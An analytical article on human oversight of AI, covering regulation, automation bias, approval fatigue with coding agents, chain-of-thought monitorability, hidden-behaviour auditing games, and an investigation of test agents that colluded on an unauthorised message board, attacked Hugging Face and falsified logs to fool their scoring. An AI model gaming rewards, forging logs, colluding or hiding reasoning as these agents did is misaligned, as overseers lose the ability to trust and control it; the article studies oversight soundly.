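The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this rule, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The revised guidance recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic and validation in plain language. Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption, because the professional would not have time to review its reasons. The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives only one recommendation, and does not intend to enforce the device rules against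 it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

This rule links explanation to oversight more closely than the AI Act does, since the explanation must make independent review possible. It also accounts for the time that review takes. Software that fails the test is allowed only if its developer complies with the device rules, which gives developers a commercial reason to make their software's advice easier to check.

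However, the FDA's condition concerns what a professional could do with the information, not what she actually does with it. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, sometimes with a model's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. A developer could therefore meet the condition with a clear explanation that makes bad advice more convincing.

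### Whether overseers can do what the law expects

Green objects that older oversight policies assume people can catch errors that experiments show they miss. This objection applies only partly to the AI Act. Article 14 mentions automation bias. It also treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, so the overseer isn't supposed to be the only protection.

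Article 14 of the AI Act responds to automation bias mainly by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts too much of the responsibility on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a warning on every screen would not give an overworked caseworker more time. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the duty is easy to enforce, since a regulator would have to establish whether an overseer was sufficiently aware of the bias.

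The Omnibus has weakened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to help their staff develop that knowledge. Once Article 26 applies, it will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

Training and authority may not be enough for effective oversight if the employer's interests conflict with fairness. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

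The Act requires two people to confirm a system's output only when a remote biometric system identifies somebody, for example by their face. Both people must be competent, and each must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A waiver would remove the check in areas where a false match could do serious harm.

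The EDPS recommends that organisations consider using a second reviewer more widely, either to check the first person's decision or to judge the case without knowing that decision, so that it cannot influence them. It also discusses reviewing a sample when an office makes too many decisions to check them all, but warns that harm may already have happened by the time of the review and that people outside the sample gain no immediate protection.

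It also presents a proposal by Laux that starts from distrust of the overseers. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, share decisions among several people and limit each body's powers. People affected could go to court, and organisations would publish tests of how well their oversight works. Laux admits that none of this would guarantee a safe system. In the benefits office, the published tests would probably help most, because they could reveal that caseworkers were missing errors early enough to spare thousands of claimants an appeal.

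Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. The European Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the Omnibus extends this task to Article 26, so the guidance should cover organisations that use AI systems as well as those that supply them. The technical standards are late, and without them companies have no agreed way to show that their oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would let the requirements change with the evidence.

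Even good standards will need a way to measure how effective oversight is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, and describes a technique from security screening that could provide such a measure. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times, then tells the screeners which ones they caught and which they missed.

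The benefits office could do something similar by adding invented claims with wrong scores to the caseworkers' queues. If the caseworkers caught 30 out of 50, the office could estimate that they catch about 60% of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 370 invented claims. The office would also have to count how often caseworkers overrode correct scores. The AI Act sets no minimum for either figure, so a regulator would still have to decide whether catching 60% of errors was effective oversight.

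## Does the pairing still work for AI agents and large language models?

A test with invented claims is easy to run when each claim gets a single score that is either right or wrong. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in many steps, usually by having a language model operate other software, so the caseworker has much more to judge. Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud model with an agent. For each claim, the agent looks up payroll records, writes to the employer, reads the reply, updates the file and, if it finds undeclared income, schedules a stop to the payment.

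If the agent takes 15 actions on each of 30 claims a day and asks permission for every action, the caseworker has to answer 450 requests, one a minute for her whole seven-and-a-half-hour day. She can't judge most of them in isolation, because whether she should approve "update the employment record" depends on what the employer wrote three steps earlier. Even if each action is right 99% of the time, about 14% of the claims will contain at least one wrong action, assuming the errors are independent.

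She has far more explanation than she had with a score of 91. The agent writes a plan in advance, describes its reasoning as it works and leaves a log of what it did. Whether this helps depends on how much of it she reads and whether it is true.

### How developers supervise software agents

Software developers were among the first to supervise agents every day. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) examined what this supervision consists of. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at the same company as the researchers.

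Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with it and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. Afterwards they reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that a quick glance was enough because the tasks were short. When developers did notice trouble, it was often from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. One found that correcting an agent halfway through a task didn't work, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

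Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code themselves. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have altered other parts.

They coped by taking shortcuts. The last column below applies each one to the benefits office.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | How it could fail |
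|---|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the work | The agent did what it planned | It planned to ask the employer for a leaving date, got no reply and guessed |
| Accept work that passes its tests | The tests cover what matters | Every letter has the right name and amount, but no test checks which weeks the wages belong to |
| Skim the summary and the changes | Serious errors stand out | A wrong date looks like any other date |
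| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows more than the reviewer | A caseworker who has never handled a foreign pension accepts its reading of the rule |

One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt safer when the agents agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence of correct work if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as Sonnet and Gemini did on the questions about overseeing AI.

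The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair for a prototype. But nobody counted the errors that got through, and the interviews covered small tasks at well-funded companies. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight may have to rely on the same shortcuts for far more work.

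### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from the company's programming agent. Most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it is replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, an on-screen approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect. The researchers gave the same commands to the automated check. Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

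| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89.0%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, six more than the automated check alone. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

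The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A rough guess is that the testers refused harmless commands about as often as ordinary users refuse requests of any kind, which is 3% of the time. By the signal detection formulas, their sensitivity would then be about 0.8 and their threshold about 1.9, meaning that they could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones slightly but rarely objected. With a threshold of 1, they would have caught about 40% of the dangerous commands but also refused 16% of the harmless ones, which few developers would tolerate.

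Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users could choose their mode and a model graded the harm.

People approved plans much less readily, rejecting 39% of those the agent showed them. They may often have done so because they wanted something different built, not because they saw a danger. Still, a plan is a decision that a person can understand as a whole, and these users evidently read many of them. With experience, people seem to rely even less on approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of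 interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and small-team customers in August 2026, and in October announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

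### Overseers who lose the ability to oversee

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, argues that this habit of approving is part of a larger problem, in which overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who keep approving requests stop paying attention, which developers call approval fatigue. People who no longer do the underlying work get less practice at it, and so become worse at judging how an agent does it. As agents improve, overseers need to step in less often and are less prepared when they must. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

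The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. This would make the next overseer's job harder, even though no developer intended it.

Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit any AI system, such as asking overseers for their own view first, planting known errors and rotating staff. They also make these suggestions:

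- The agent finishes a sensible unit of work, then presents all its changes for review together.
- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Staff regularly do the work without AI, to keep up their skills.
- Nobody oversees work that they benefit from approving.

The paper also answers some objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations are necessary, but say that people need attention and judgement to use them, and both run out. A third is that training on people's preferences will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that people often prefer fluent,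 agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

The evidence for fatigue is better than the evidence for lost skill. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so years without practice can't have caused it. For lasting effects, the paper relies mostly on research into older kinds of automation and on studies of people using chatbots for other work, such as writing essays. Nobody has yet followed a group of agent overseers long enough to measure lasting effects, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis, though a plausible one.

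The remedies in the two papers overlap, since both would spare people most of the small decisions. The benefits office could let software check that each letter goes to the right address, and ask the caseworker to decide only whether to stop a payment, with the payroll dates and the employer's reply in front of her. She would make at most 30 decisions a day instead of 450. The automated check can block a bad action, but the office would still need somebody to answer to the claimant when the agent wrongly stops a payment.

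### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. An overseer who reads it might learn that the agent never received the employer's reply, which its final report leaves out. But the text can be unfaithful in at least three ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each of them with a test:

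- The model may settle on an answer first and make up reasons for it afterwards. Researchers check whether the reasoning mentions a planted hint that changed the answer.
- The model may need to write the text in order to reach its answer, although the words don't describe what it computes. Researchers change or remove parts of the text and see whether performance falls as it should.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers reword the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact words were doing some hidden work.

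Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. In the benefits office, someone could ask whether the first of two claimants earned more, then separately ask whether the second did. If the model says yes both times and argues well for each answer, at least one argument can't be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

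*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that rates of faithfulness vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One of these experiments found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only one kind of hint, which relied on the model's tendency to agree with the user.

Developers now publish some measurements of their own. According to Davies and Bearman, who reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but it still released the model. No leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and each uses its own methods, so nobody can reliably compare models from different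 companies.

An overseer needs to know whether reading the reasoning will help her catch misconduct, which researchers call monitorability. This is not quite the same as faithfulness, since a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out something important. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes this distinction its thesis. A direct way to measure monitorability is to give one monitor only the agent's actions and another the actions and the reasoning, then compare how much misconduct each catches. If the second monitor does no better, the reasoning is not helping, even if it appears faithful. The monitors are usually AI models, since no person could read so much text.

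Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some version of this comparison. Davies and Bearman also want developers to let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning, because otherwise nobody can verify the published figures. Companies have reason to hesitate because competitors could use the text to train their own models.

Developers could also make this evidence unreliable by using it carelessly. If a developer penalised an agent whenever it wrote that it meant to skip a check, the agent might learn to skip the check without writing down its intention, which would make the log look better but leave the overseer knowing less.

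### Looking for a hidden objective

Interpretability tools offer another way to check a model, by examining its internal activity instead of its words. Researchers have tested such tools in auditing games, in which investigators look for a fault deliberately trained into a model. In a 2025 game, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams discovered its objective. In another game that year, investigators who could only question the models and read their answers failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

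People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to them. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

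| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes many opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A second AI that gives the model many plain texts to continue | 58.0% |

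The three best tools make the model produce a great deal of unusual text and don't look inside it. Tools that do look inside helped with some models, but less. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, though they did help with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts without them and in 8 with them, because they revealed features related to regulation, prompting the investigator to ask about regulation. With some other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 attempts.

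The investigator often had the right evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one.

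A person's knowledge might contribute most here. Someone who had caught students copying out expected answers might have recognised the pattern at once. But no people took part in the experiment, so we don't know how much they would have added, and a stronger AI investigator might have made the connection too. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour. On the most difficult group of models, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%.

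### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers.

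METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an unreleased research model. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them.

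Motives are harder to establish than actions. According to METR, the agents seemed to care mainly about learning how the scoring worked, and less about stealing answers. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it to help the others. This evidence comes largely from the agents' own reasoning, so it is reliable only to the extent that the reasoning is faithful. But the investigators could also trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and compare what agents said with what they did.

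In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the log to show something other than the command that ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out better forgeries. The agents falsified the logs to deceive the scoring software, which they wrongly assumed would read them. They didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. Investigators can't count on future agents to leave their reasoning undisguised.

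The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. It sometimes described the agents' actions too charitably, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR checked what it could, but acknowledges that it probably missed errors and might not have noticed if the model had lied.

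Other gaps came from the terms of the investigation. The researchers couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans for fixing those safeguards. The crash investigators in Tempe could trace the causes back to Uber's staffing and its decision to delay braking. METR could describe in detail what the agents did, but it couldn't judge the decisions of the people who had launched tens of thousands of them.

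Of those decisions, the one not to run OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' reasoning seems especially important. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that the system would probably have caught the activity. For days, the agents wrote down what they were doing, but no person or program read it in time to stop them.

METR has called for fuller investigations into whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR estimates that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data, and METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. But METR could only request records, and OpenAI could delete any non-public information before publication. METR also admits that it made some choices in drafting the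 report out of concern that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason for that concern.
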